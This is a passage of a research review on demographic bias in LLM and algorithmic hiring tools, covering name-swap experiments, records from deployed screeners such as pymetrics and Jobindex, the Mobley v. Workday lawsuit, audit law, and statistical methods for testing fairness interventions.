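Most of this effect probably isn't demographic bias, because swapping names within a group, such as one White woman's name for another, had about the same effect. Replacing line breaks with spaces made Mistral's model drop 73% of the résumés in its top five. A résumé reaches the top five partly because its name and layout happen to suit the model, so almost any change is likely to push it down.

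The difference between changing a man's name to a woman's and the reverse is better evidence of gender bias, since a general sensitivity to name changes should affect both equally. Mistral's embedding model dropped 63% of the résumés when a man's name became a woman's, but 28% for the reverse. The other three embedding models, two from OpenAI and one from Cohere, reacted more strongly when a woman's name became a man's, so these models are not all biased in the same direction.

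*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of test at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. LLMs write a neutral résumé for each fictitious candidate, plus nine variants that add details such as gender, age or disability. An embedding model ranks the résumés, and software grades the results as pass, investigate or fail. In a worked example with five jobs and 100 candidates, 86 of 90 checks passed and none failed. Depending on the variant, 84% to 92% of the top ten candidates stayed in the top ten.

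But most of these checks could miss a bias against a whole group, because the system ranks each variant only against the same variant of the other candidates. If the model lowered every woman's score by the same amount, the order within a list of women wouldn't change, and the checks based on rank would still pass.

The check on scores could detect such a bias, and it found average shifts of at most 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1, all upwards. Whether 0.0074 is small depends on how close the candidates' scores are. The variants also change several things at once. One combines a woman's North African name with a long commute, fluency in Arabic and a disability, so the test can't isolate the effect of gender.

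### Choosing between two applicants

A third design puts two applicants in the same prompt. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which applicant was more qualified. The résumés had different content, so Rozado asked again with the names swapped. The test covered 70 professions and produced 30,690 usable answers.

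The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. A model that ignored the names and picked the same résumé in both rounds would have chosen the man once and the woman once. The share of pairs in which the woman won both rounds was therefore about 14 percentage points higher than the share in which the man won both.

Stating each applicant's gender on the résumé made the preference for women stronger. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label the man's résumé got, the preference disappeared. When the models rated each résumé alone from 1 to 10, women's average scores were negligibly higher.

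A tiny difference in scores can decide a close comparison, so we should expect some increase. But a gap of 0.1 standard deviations would put the woman ahead in only about 53% of pairs if the résumés in a pair differed as much as résumés in general. Either Rozado's pairs were unusually close in quality, or the models respond more strongly to gender when a man and a woman are presented side by side.

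Most models also tended to choose the first résumé listed. The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, published a second study, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), in which twenty models chose between a man and a woman for promotions, university places, mortgages and other benefits. They chose the woman in 56.4% of cases and the person listed first in 57.2%, so being listed first helped an applicant about as much as being a woman.

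The order effect can't explain the overall preference for women, because each pair appeared with the genders in both orders. When the choice was about whom to lay off, evict or blame, the models picked the man slightly more often, in 51.3% of cases, so the preference wasn't simply a tendency to name the woman.

Race had much less effect than gender in the second study. The models chose White applicants very slightly less often when the applications included ethnicity, and this difference disappeared when names were the only sign of ethnicity.

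### Small averages and large single differences

Roy and colleagues, who compared six ways of judging a résumé, also tested whether names changed the scores. They made 80 versions of each résumé with Indian names, 40 with men's first names and 40 with women's. They compared the scores for surnames from protected castes and tribes with those for other surnames, and found no significant difference in any of four models.

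Some individual scores were still far apart. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same software résumé 55 out of 100 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". DeepSeek gave the same surgeon's résumé 30 for "Rahul Damor" and 70 for "Rahul Tiwari". Roy and colleagues class Nadar and Damor as protected-group surnames. Other large differences favored the protected group, which is how the average can stay near zero. The researchers found these examples by searching the results afterwards, so they are extremes, and part of each gap may be variation between runs.

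A parallel test used US names for men and women from five racial and ethnic groups. It found 29 significant differences, all in Nemotron-3-Ultra. Nemotron gave one surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

The four models showed strong gender stereotypes when they wrote text. When asked to invent names for orthopaedic surgeons, they produced women's names at most 0.24% of the time, while at least 91% of the names they invented for obstetricians and gynaecologists were women's. They showed no comparable bias when they scored résumés against a job description, so stereotypes in a model's writing poorly predict bias in its decisions.

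Names can also affect a decision indirectly, because recruiters may read a summary of a résumé instead of the résumé itself, and the wording of the summary can depend on the name. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of 1,073 artificial résumés, with each résumé appearing under eight names that differed in race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that explained how well the applicant suited the job. Almost none of the summaries contained the applicant's name.

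On average, the names barely affected the length, tone or factual content of the summaries. The differences were concentrated in the fourth sentence of a few summaries. For one applicant for a chief executive's job, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and of "staff management" under a Black man's. Only the second phrase describes something the applicant has done.

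To test whether such wording matters, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma score each applicant's fit from 1 to 10 based on the original résumé, the whole summary or only the summary's fourth sentence. The table shows how often the highest and lowest scores for the same résumé under eight names differed by at least two points.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
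| Original résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| Fourth sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |

The judges were much less consistent when they read only the fourth sentence, though no group consistently gained or lost. When they read the whole summary, the results were close to those for the original résumé. The extra risk therefore arises mainly when recruiters read only the evaluation.

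Nghiem and colleagues also ran each prompt twice with the same name. When changing the name produced an unusually large change in the fourth sentence, there was a 72% to 88% chance that rerunning the prompt with the same name did too. Changing the name therefore mostly affected summaries that were unstable anyway. A company could find many of these cases by running the same résumé twice, without knowing the applicant's race or gender.

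### What else a name reveals

A name is an imperfect signal of race and gender because it can also suggest age, social class or region. Some names are much more common than others in the text that models learn from, and Wilson and Caliskan found that this affected which résumés their models selected. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the problem by giving everyone the surname Williams and matching first names by frequency when they swapped names within a group. They acknowledge that class and age are harder to separate.

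Nghiem and colleagues' results suggest that race matters beyond the particular name. In seven of eight tests, two names from the same racial group were less likely to produce a large difference in wording than two names from different groups. Differences in name length had no effect. Seshadri and colleagues found that swaps within a group matter as much as swaps between groups, but the two findings don't conflict because Seshadri and colleagues tested embedding models and Nghiem and colleagues tested chat models.

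Researchers usually choose names that strongly suggest one group. Most people's names are less distinctive, so the effect on the average applicant may be smaller than in the experiments. But real résumés also contain other clues to an applicant's group. When Seshadri and colleagues added matching clubs, awards and volunteer work, the share of résumés that dropped off the shortlist rose by another 16 percentage points for changes from White to Black and by 3 points for changes from Black to White. Changing names also can't test how a model treats non-binary applicants, because a reader can't infer their gender from a name.

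Some models score a résumé differently when it has any name on it, so a résumé without a name may not be a neutral baseline. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that a Gemini model gave an underqualified applicant lower scores with either a man's or a woman's name than with none, while a Claude model gave a well-qualified applicant higher scores with either kind of name.

In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o-mini scored résumés for human resources jobs 0.52 points below the original when they signalled a man and 0.34 points below it when they signalled a woman. The difference between the genders is only 0.18 points, so treating the first figure alone as a penalty for being a man would overstate the gap.

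### Why the direction differs

Chat models mostly favour women in these experiments, but the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the model and the task. Gao and colleagues suggest that the bias reversed after 2023 because of changes in post-training, the stage in which developers use examples and ratings to teach a model how to respond. In their account, GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced biases from its training text, later post-training pushed models towards favouring women and Black applicants, and recent methods have brought them closer to neutral.

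This is a hypothesis, because the study doesn't compare any model before and after post-training. Gao and colleagues support it by saying that models which favour Black names also tend to favour women, as a common cause would predict. But across the 13 models with both figures, the correlation between the race and gender gaps in the table is only 0.31, and it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. The later models with the largest race gaps are not the ones with the largest gender gaps.

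Rozado lists other possible sources, including the selection of text for the first stage of training, synthetic training data from older models and hidden instructions that developers add to prompts. Some developers publish both the original and the post-trained version of a model. Giving both versions the same pairs of applicants would test the post-training hypothesis more directly.

Differences between older and newer models can't fully explain why the studies disagree, since studies of models from the same period also disagree. Embedding models measure how similar two texts are and don't follow an instruction to judge an applicant, so any effect of training chat models to avoid bias may not carry over to them. That may be why some embedding models still favour men. But the models Seshadri and colleagues tested leaned in different directions, so an employer can't tell which group a system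 favours just from knowing that it uses embeddings.

How explicitly the prompt indicates gender changes the size of the effect. In Rozado's second study, the models chose women in 54.1% of cases when only the names indicated gender and in 56.4% when the prompt also stated it. But the earlier study of news and job recommendations by Xu and colleagues found larger differences for names than for stated gender. Models don't seem to respond to explicit labels the same way in every task.

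The job advert may matter too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, describes earlier work in which adverts for male-dominated fields emphasised leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT repeated this emphasis when it evaluated applicants. A model that favours women when given only a job title could therefore behave differently with a full advert. Gao and colleagues' prompts contained only the title and basic details of the posting, so their results can't rule this out.

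Race and gender can also interact. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by An, Huang and colleagues in which several models scored women's names higher but Black men's names lower. Gao and colleagues average over both genders when they compare races. If a model favoured Black women by 4 points and disfavoured Black men by 2, they would report a 1-point advantage for Black applicants.

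## Records from deployed hiring systems

Records from deployed hiring systems can show who applies for a job and how the software treats them, which experiments with invented applicants can't. Vendors seldom share these records, and the most detailed independent study of such records covers a system that didn't use a language model.

### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

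Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as trust, planning and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random players in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58% of applicants. The researchers count the others as rejected, because a position drew about 2,400 applications on average and employers were unlikely to consider people the software hadn't recommended.

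These models scored gameplay rather than résumés, so the results can't show which groups a language model would favour. They do show how much an audit's result depends on its method.

| Group | Recommended | Impact ratio, all data pooled | Average ratio across positions | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.8% |
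| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 10.6% |

With all the data pooled, every group passes the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and pooling lets gaps in opposite directions cancel out. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data.

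Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, or about 40,000. If the models had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of these applications would have passed. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points, so most of these cases are probably not borderline. Grouping the positions into broad occupations hid nearly all of these gaps. Only Black and Asian applicants for architecture and engineering jobs had a ratio below 0.8.

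To count as adverse impact, a gap had to be both large and statistically significant. If a model recommends 60% of 200 White applicants and 45% of 20 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.75, but the gap could easily be due to chance. With 200 Black applicants and the same rates, it would be clearly significant. The test therefore detects bias more easily in positions with many applicants, which helps explain why the tenth of positions with adverse impact account for a quarter of the applications. Before the correction for multiple tests, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact.

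The test also compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, and the best result is partly due to chance. This lowers the other groups' ratios even if the model is fair. But it should affect Hispanic applicants about as much as Black applicants, since the two groups are similar in size. Only 6 of 748 positions showed adverse impact against Hispanic applicants, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the result for Black applicants.

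The company tried to remove such gaps before it released a model. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers had inspected seven models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. One possible reason for the later gaps is that applicants for a particular job differed from the people in the company's test data.

### Gender and missing data

Gender made little difference overall. The models recommended 55.1% of women and 55.7% of men. Seventeen positions, or 1.75% of those tested, showed adverse impact against women, and one showed it against men.

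The results are less reassuring when applicants are grouped by both gender and race. Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and Black men sent 35% of theirs to positions with adverse impact against Black men. Both figures exceed the 26% for Black applicants as a whole, but they aren't directly comparable with it. Each group's selection rate is divided by the highest rate of any group, and splitting applicants into more groups tends to raise that highest rate, which lowers the ratios.

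About 52% of applicants have no recorded gender and 60% have no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, so they couldn't test many of the 1,746 positions.

Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total harm. They are probably right about the number of people affected, since some applicants with missing data must have applied to the same positions. But the gap within a position could be larger or smaller than it appears, because people who disclose their race may differ from those who don't.

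### Rejected by every employer

The same records show that when many employers use one vendor, that vendor may recommend some applicants for none of the positions they apply for. Among people who applied for four positions, pymetrics recommended 10% for none of them. If each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, 42%, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Among people who applied for ten positions, the share recommended for none was 4%, but that was only about 21 of 522 people.

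Bommasani and colleagues ran the same analysis on the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, in which employers used a mixture of human and automated screening. The number of applicants rejected by every employer was about what would be expected if the employers had decided independently.

This is partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days and used 42 of its models for more than one company. The data contains no separate measure of ability, so some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for every job they applied for. In a simulation with 939 applicants and 495 models, even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models.

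Something similar could happen with LLMs if many vendors build on the same few models. A bias that keeps an applicant from getting one interview in a test could then keep the same person from getting interviews at many companies.

### A deployed ranker that reads résumés

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, uses a cross-encoder, which is closer to an LLM reranker. It reads a job advert and a résumé together and scores the pair, as MonoT5 does with a query and a document. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyses 58,765 jobs that the portal's recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works at Jobindex, and only he had access to the data.

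For each job, the model recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could check this list before searching the database themselves, or skip it. They couldn't see candidates' names, photos or gender. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021, so the researchers inferred it from first names where it was missing.

The table shows women's selection rate divided by men's, averaged over the months. The first row covers the top of the model's list, cut to the number of people the recruiter contacted.

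| Candidates | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|
| Top of the model's list, all jobs | 0.70 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| People contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |
| – from the list itself | 0.79 |
| – from the recruiters' own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the model together produce fairer lists than either alone. They suggest that the model's gap may come from its training data, some of which dates from when recruiters could see names and photos.

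The evidence that checking the list makes recruiters fairer is weak, because they chose which jobs to check it for. The top of the model's list had a ratio of 0.71 for those jobs. Given the overall figure of 0.70, it must have been about 0.68 for the jobs where recruiters skipped the list. The two sets of jobs therefore already differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter made a choice, and the difference in the people contacted was only 0.04. (The paper gives the latter as 0.063, which doesn't match its own averages.)

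There is better evidence that recruiters partly corrected the model. On the jobs where they checked the list, the recommendations had a ratio of 0.71, and recruiters contacted people from that list at a ratio of 0.79.

None of these ratios measures the model's bias, because they compare the people selected with everyone in the database. If Jobindex had more vacancies for electricians than for nurses, even a fair ranker would recommend more men. But occupation can't explain the whole gap, because when Kaya and Bogers compared candidates within job categories, recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men in about 85% of the 87 categories. Differences in experience or location could still account for some of the remaining gap.

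Neither Jobindex nor pymetrics used a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, so their records can't confirm or rule out the preference for women that many chat models showed when researchers changed only the applicant's name.

### What records and experiments each miss

Records capture the effects of all differences between groups, including those that a name-swapping experiment holds constant. The pymetrics models never received a name, so every model would have passed a name-swapping test. The adverse impact came from differences in how people played the games.

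Records can also miss effects that experiments find. For example, changing the name sometimes changed Gemini-2.5-flash's answers, but the answers favoured women and men about equally often.

Records also can't show whether a gap is justified. A model may recommend fewer people from one group because it undervalues them, or because fewer of the group's applicants had a skill the job requires. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of who would do the work well. Under US law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the employer acted illegally.

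### Do human reviewers correct the model?

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this removes bias by asking 528 people in the US to choose three of five applicants to interview. Two applicants were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers dropped any trial in which a participant chose him.

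Participants had four minutes per job. They first chose without help, then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had set these recommendations to favour one group by a chosen amount. The "moderate" levels came from tests of real embedding models. Since participants had to pick three of the four qualified men, they always chose two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often White applicants were the majority.

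| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed the recommendations closely in both directions. When the system was moderately biased, they favoured White applicants at a rate within about six percentage points of the system's.

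The 90% figure refers to majorities, not to individual applicants' chances. It means that participants chose about 95% of the White applicants and 55% of the others. The resulting impact ratio of 0.58 would still be well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

The recommendations influenced even people who rated them as poor. For high-status jobs, these people chose mostly White candidates about 45 percentage points less often when the system recommended only non-White candidates than when it gave no recommendations. First taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status seemed to make choices up to 13 points less stereotypical, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

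The design made it easy to go along with the system. The four main applicants were about equally qualified, so following a biased recommendation never meant rejecting someone clearly better. The system also never recommended the unqualified applicant, which may have made it look competent. Wilson and colleagues didn't test gender, and most of their participants, recruited online, had little or no hiring experience.

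Unlike Wilson and colleagues' participants, the Jobindex recruiters were professionals who could search for other candidates and later saw how people responded to their messages. Any of these differences could explain why the recruiters corrected part of the model's gap while the participants mostly reproduced the bias. An employer can't know whether human review will remove a bias without comparing the model's list with the people reviewers select.

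### Mobley v. Workday

A California lawsuit is testing whether a vendor of hiring software can be liable for discrimination. According to the legal blog Labor and Employment Law Insights, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and got no offers. He alleges that Workday's AI recommendation system discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs over forty allege that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025).

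The court's rulings so far concern which claims can proceed:

- In July 2024, it dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.
- On 16 May 2025, it gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on age, which lets other applicants over forty join. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" at this stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join.
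- In January 2026, Workday argued that federal age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, as two appeals courts have held. HR Dive covered the resulting decision, a partial loss for the company.
- In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss further claims, as Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports. The disputed claims involved disability discrimination and California employment law.

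None of these rulings finds that Workday's system discriminated against anyone. In the 2025 order, the court accepted only that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a common policy of using the system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants. If the case is decided on statistics, the choice between pooling data across employers and testing each position separately could matter as much as it did for pymetrics.

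### What the law requires of audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit before using an automated hiring tool, and to repeat it every year. They must publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with poor results can stay in use.

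The city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from several employers, and its example appears to merge it all. A race audit of merged data would have given pymetrics a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and missed the 82 positions with adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues recommend calculating a ratio for each position instead. They also cite research showing that employers have wide discretion to decide the law doesn't cover their tools, so a missing audit doesn't necessarily mean an employer has broken the law.

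The EU's AI Act classifies software for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. Providers have to manage risks, check their data for possible bias, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it, but the Act doesn't prescribe an impact ratio. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

The US federal government is moving away from disparate impact as a test of discrimination. In 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 called for less enforcement on this basis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment law, had supported Mobley earlier in his case, citing guidance on AI and adverse impact that it later deleted.

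In July 2026, the EEOC voted to propose ending the reports in which larger employers give the race and sex of their staff, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. By October, it had also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

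If the guidelines were withdrawn, applicants could still bring disparate-impact claims, because Congress wrote those claims into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. But employers would lose the official threshold that most audits use. Ending the staff reports would affect audits of ranking software less directly, since the reports cover a company's employees, not the applicants its software rejected.

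## How a fairness intervention is tested

Suppose a company adds "Do not consider gender" to its hiring prompt and reports that women's impact ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.85. The new ratio passes the four-fifths rule, but the instruction may not have caused the increase. The second batch of applicants could have included more qualified women, or the ratio could vary that much from run to run. The model might also be picking worse candidates of both genders.

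### What a trial has to report

A sound trial uses the same job adverts, applicants and starting order before and after the intervention. In search, the reranker has to receive the same candidates both times, or a change in the initial retrieval could explain the result. Refusals can also spoil the comparison if, for example, the new instruction makes the model refuse 20 of 100 requests and the researchers drop those 20, because the two averages then no longer cover the same requests.

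Researchers should choose the fairness measure, the groups, the length of the list and the treatment of missing data before they see any results. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, show how much these choices matter. They built 61,440 versions of a model that predicts who has public health insurance in the US, then calculated the same fairness measure in 28 ways for each, for example by merging all minorities into one group, leaving out small groups or using only data from Los Angeles. The measure runs from 0 (fair) to 1 (unfair), and for 94.51% of the models the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart.

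Very small groups probably explain part of this. One option scores a model by the largest gap between any two racial groups. The smallest group made up about 0.01% of the training data, so a handful of people could push the score close to 1. Even so, a company could make an unfair model look fair without changing it. Simson and colleagues call this "fairness hacking" and recommend reporting the results for every combination of choices.

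A trial also needs a quality measure, such as nDCG or the share of shortlisted applicants who meet the job's requirements, and repeated runs of both the old and the new version, because a single run of each can't separate the intervention's effect from ordinary variation. As in the recommender experiments, an irrelevant edit, such as adding "Read each application carefully", is a useful control. If it changes the impact ratio as much as "Do not consider gender" does, the wording about gender probably isn't the cause of the change.

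Finally, the researchers should test the method on data they didn't use to develop it. If they tried ten wordings and kept the one with the best ratio, part of its advantage is luck. To get an estimate that isn't inflated by that choice, they can run the chosen wording once on new jobs and applicants.

### Weighing fairness against quality

Many interventions raise fairness but lower quality, so researchers need a way to weigh the gain against the loss. One option is to set a quality floor, such as allowing nDCG to fall by at most 0.01, and then pick the fairest setting that meets it. This rule is simple, but researchers have to justify the limit they choose. Even when the average loss is within that limit, quality can fall much further on a few searches.

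Another option is to run the method at several strengths and plot fairness against quality. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. The settings that no other dominates form the Pareto frontier. Choosing among them means deciding how much quality to give up for more fairness.

A small example can be drawn from *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, in which Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) applied three reordering methods to the output of a music recommender. Their fairness measures concern individual items instead of groups, but the comparison works the same way. The measures are higher when the system spreads its recommendations more evenly.

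| Method | nDCG | Fairness (entropy) | Fairness (Jain index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reordering | 0.261 | 0.671 | 0.082 |
| Greedy substitution | 0.252 | 0.705 | 0.095 |
| Borda count | 0.170 | 0.801 | 0.216 |
| CombMNZ | 0.115 | 0.810 | 0.215 |

Greedy substitution slightly lowers nDCG and only slightly improves fairness. CombMNZ is barely on the Pareto frontier when fairness is measured by entropy, and Borda count dominates it when the Jain index is used. A different recommender in the same study scored 0.247 for nDCG and 0.707 for entropy without reordering, almost the same as greedy substitution. A trial should therefore also check whether switching models would work as well as reordering.

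The third option is a single combined score. A plain average is a poor choice because whichever component varies more will dominate it. Rampisela and colleagues prefer to estimate the best achievable combinations of fairness and relevance from the test data and measure how far each system is from a chosen one. The two methods gave different winners in 29% of comparisons between real systems and 74% of comparisons between artificial ones. The choice of combined score therefore matters, but these results don't show that the distance is the right one.

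The TREC Fair Ranking track multiplies its two measures:

M1 = AWRF × nDCG

A system with an AWRF of 0.90 and an nDCG of 0.70 has an M1 score of 0.63. So does a system with an AWRF of 0.84 and an nDCG of 0.75, whose rankings are less fair but more relevant. A reader who sees only M1 can't distinguish the two systems.

Multiplying nDCG by AWRF gives more influence to whichever score has the larger percentage differences between entries. Among the 2022 entries, the highest nDCG was 40% above the lowest, while the highest AWRF was only 19% above the lowest, so nDCG had more influence. Ekstrand and colleagues report that the winner had the best nDCG (0.724) but a lower AWRF (0.499) than several other entries, and that a system that ranked for relevance alone tied for second place.

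The imbalance can be much worse. For the six equally qualified applicants in the earlier example, AWRF ranged from 0.984 to 0.9995 across all possible orders. Going from the least fair order to the fairest would raise M1 by only 1.6%, so a 2% loss of nDCG would more than cancel the gain. Researchers who report M1 should always report both components.

### Results that look fair but aren't

A system that ranks applicants at random can get an excellent fairness score. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a job, and five of each are qualified. A model's top ten has seven men and three women, and eight of the ten are qualified. A random ranking would close the gender gap, with five men and five women in the top ten on average, but only one of the ten would be qualified, because a random ranking ignores qualifications as well as gender.

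Random output is a useful baseline for debiasing methods. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) describes the Fairea benchmark, which replaces a model's decisions at random until they satisfy a fairness condition. If a debiasing method loses as much accuracy as random replacement for the same gain in fairness, it is no better than adding noise.

A method can also close a gap by lowering quality for every group. Suppose a film recommender's average nDCG is 0.80 for men and 0.60 for women. After an intervention it is 0.50 for both, so the gap falls from 0.20 to zero, but women get worse recommendations than before. Reporting each group's quality as well as the difference shows when this has happened.

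Overcorrection is easy to miss when researchers measure bias in only one direction. For example, a model might compare 100 pairs of equally qualified applicants, each a man and a woman, and choose the man 60 times before an intervention and 25 times after it. The researchers could accurately report that selections of men fell by 58%, but the model went from 10 selections above an even split to 25 below it.

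Sometimes one measure improves while another worsens. For example, a shortlist of four might have two White men, one White woman and one Black man. If an intervention for gender replaces the Black man with a second White woman, women's share rises from 25% to 50%, but the share of Black applicants falls from 25% to zero. Two measures of the same attribute can also give different results. Mousavian and colleagues quote a passage about a boy and his mother that has balanced male and female words. A search engine could raise its neutrality score by promoting passages like this without showing readers any more female patients.

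### "Up to" figures

Papers often report their largest improvement. *FAIRLABEL* (Sengamedu and Pham, 2023), for example, reports that its method for correcting biased labels increased the impact ratio by as much as 54.2% on standard data sets. Readers can't tell from this figure how much improvement to expect on a typical data set, or what the ratio was before the correction. A ratio that rose from 0.35 to 0.54 would have increased by 54% but would still fail the four-fifths rule.

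The more combinations of model and prompt researchers try, the better the best result will look, even if the method has no effect. If they test an ineffective method on five models with four prompts each, and the 20 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold is 64%. If random variation typically moves women's share of exposure by 2 percentage points, the best of the 20 results will show a gain of nearly 4 points on average. Choosing among three fairness measures as well makes the problem worse.

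The simplest remedy is to publish all 20 results with their average. For claims of significance, researchers can also use a correction such as the Holm–Bonferroni method, which Samuel and colleagues applied in their study of reasoning rerankers. This method compares the smallest of the 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

### Showing that nothing changed

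Researchers often want to claim that an intervention did not reduce quality, or that a new model is as fair as the old one. To support either claim, they need an equivalence test with a tolerance for changes too small to matter, like the one in the study of reasoning rerankers.

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a fall larger than the tolerance, and the other does the same for a rise. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researchers can call the systems equivalent within that tolerance. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the tolerance.

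For example, an intervention might raise women's share of exposure by an average of 1 percentage point over 50 searches, with a tolerance of 3 points. The conclusion depends on the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of that average.

| Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 0.5 to 1.5 | Difference found | Equivalent |
| 1 point | −0.7 to 2.7 | No difference found | Equivalent |
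| 3 points | −4.0 to 6.0 | No difference found | Inconclusive |

With the smallest error, the change is real but too small to matter by the chosen standard. With the largest error, the researchers know very little about the change, but if they reported only the ordinary test, they might claim that nothing had changed. If quality only has to stay above a floor, testing for a fall is enough, since nobody objects to a rise.

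The test's result depends on the tolerance, which should be the smallest change that would matter in practice. A tolerance is easier to judge when it is translated into changes to a list. Replacing the man in tenth place with a woman raises women's share of the exposure in a top ten by 6.4 percentage points, so a tolerance of 3 points allows for such a swap in almost half of all searches. The tolerance of 0.05 that Samuel and colleagues used for AWRF is much harder to interpret. For the list of six applicants, it would make all possible orders equivalent, including all the men first and all the women first.

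### Does fairness have to cost quality?

If the relevance labels are correct and a ranking is already the best possible, most changes to it will reduce its quality. The systems that Rampisela and colleagues tested fit this pattern, since the most relevant system was not the fairest on any of the six data sets.

But real systems are seldom at that limit, and a ranker often has many equally good options. The average TREC query has so many relevant articles that a system can change who appears in the top ten without including anything irrelevant. On two of Rampisela and colleagues' data sets, rankings could be both nearly perfectly fair and nearly perfectly relevant by most measures, partly because users had few relevant items, which left room in each list for others. Among the insurance models of Simson and colleagues, the correlation between predictive performance and unfairness was only 0.15,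 and many models that performed about equally well had very different fairness scores.

A measured loss may also come from bias in the labels. *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) models this by giving each applicant a true merit and an observed score, with the observed score lower than the true merit for applicants from a disadvantaged group. Suppose three men have true merits of 10, 8 and 6, and three women have 9, 7 and 5, but recruiters halve the women's scores to 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5.

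| Top three | Total observed score | Total true merit |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by observed score: man, man, man | 24 | 24 |
| At least one woman in the top two: man, woman, man | 22.5 | 27 |

The rule lowers quality by 6% when measured by the recruiters' scores, but raises it by 12.5% when measured by true merit. Celis and colleagues prove that, in their model, suitable minimum numbers for each group can always recover the best ranking. When both groups have the same distribution of merit, simple proportional minimums often come close, as they did in tests on Indian engineering entrance exam scores.

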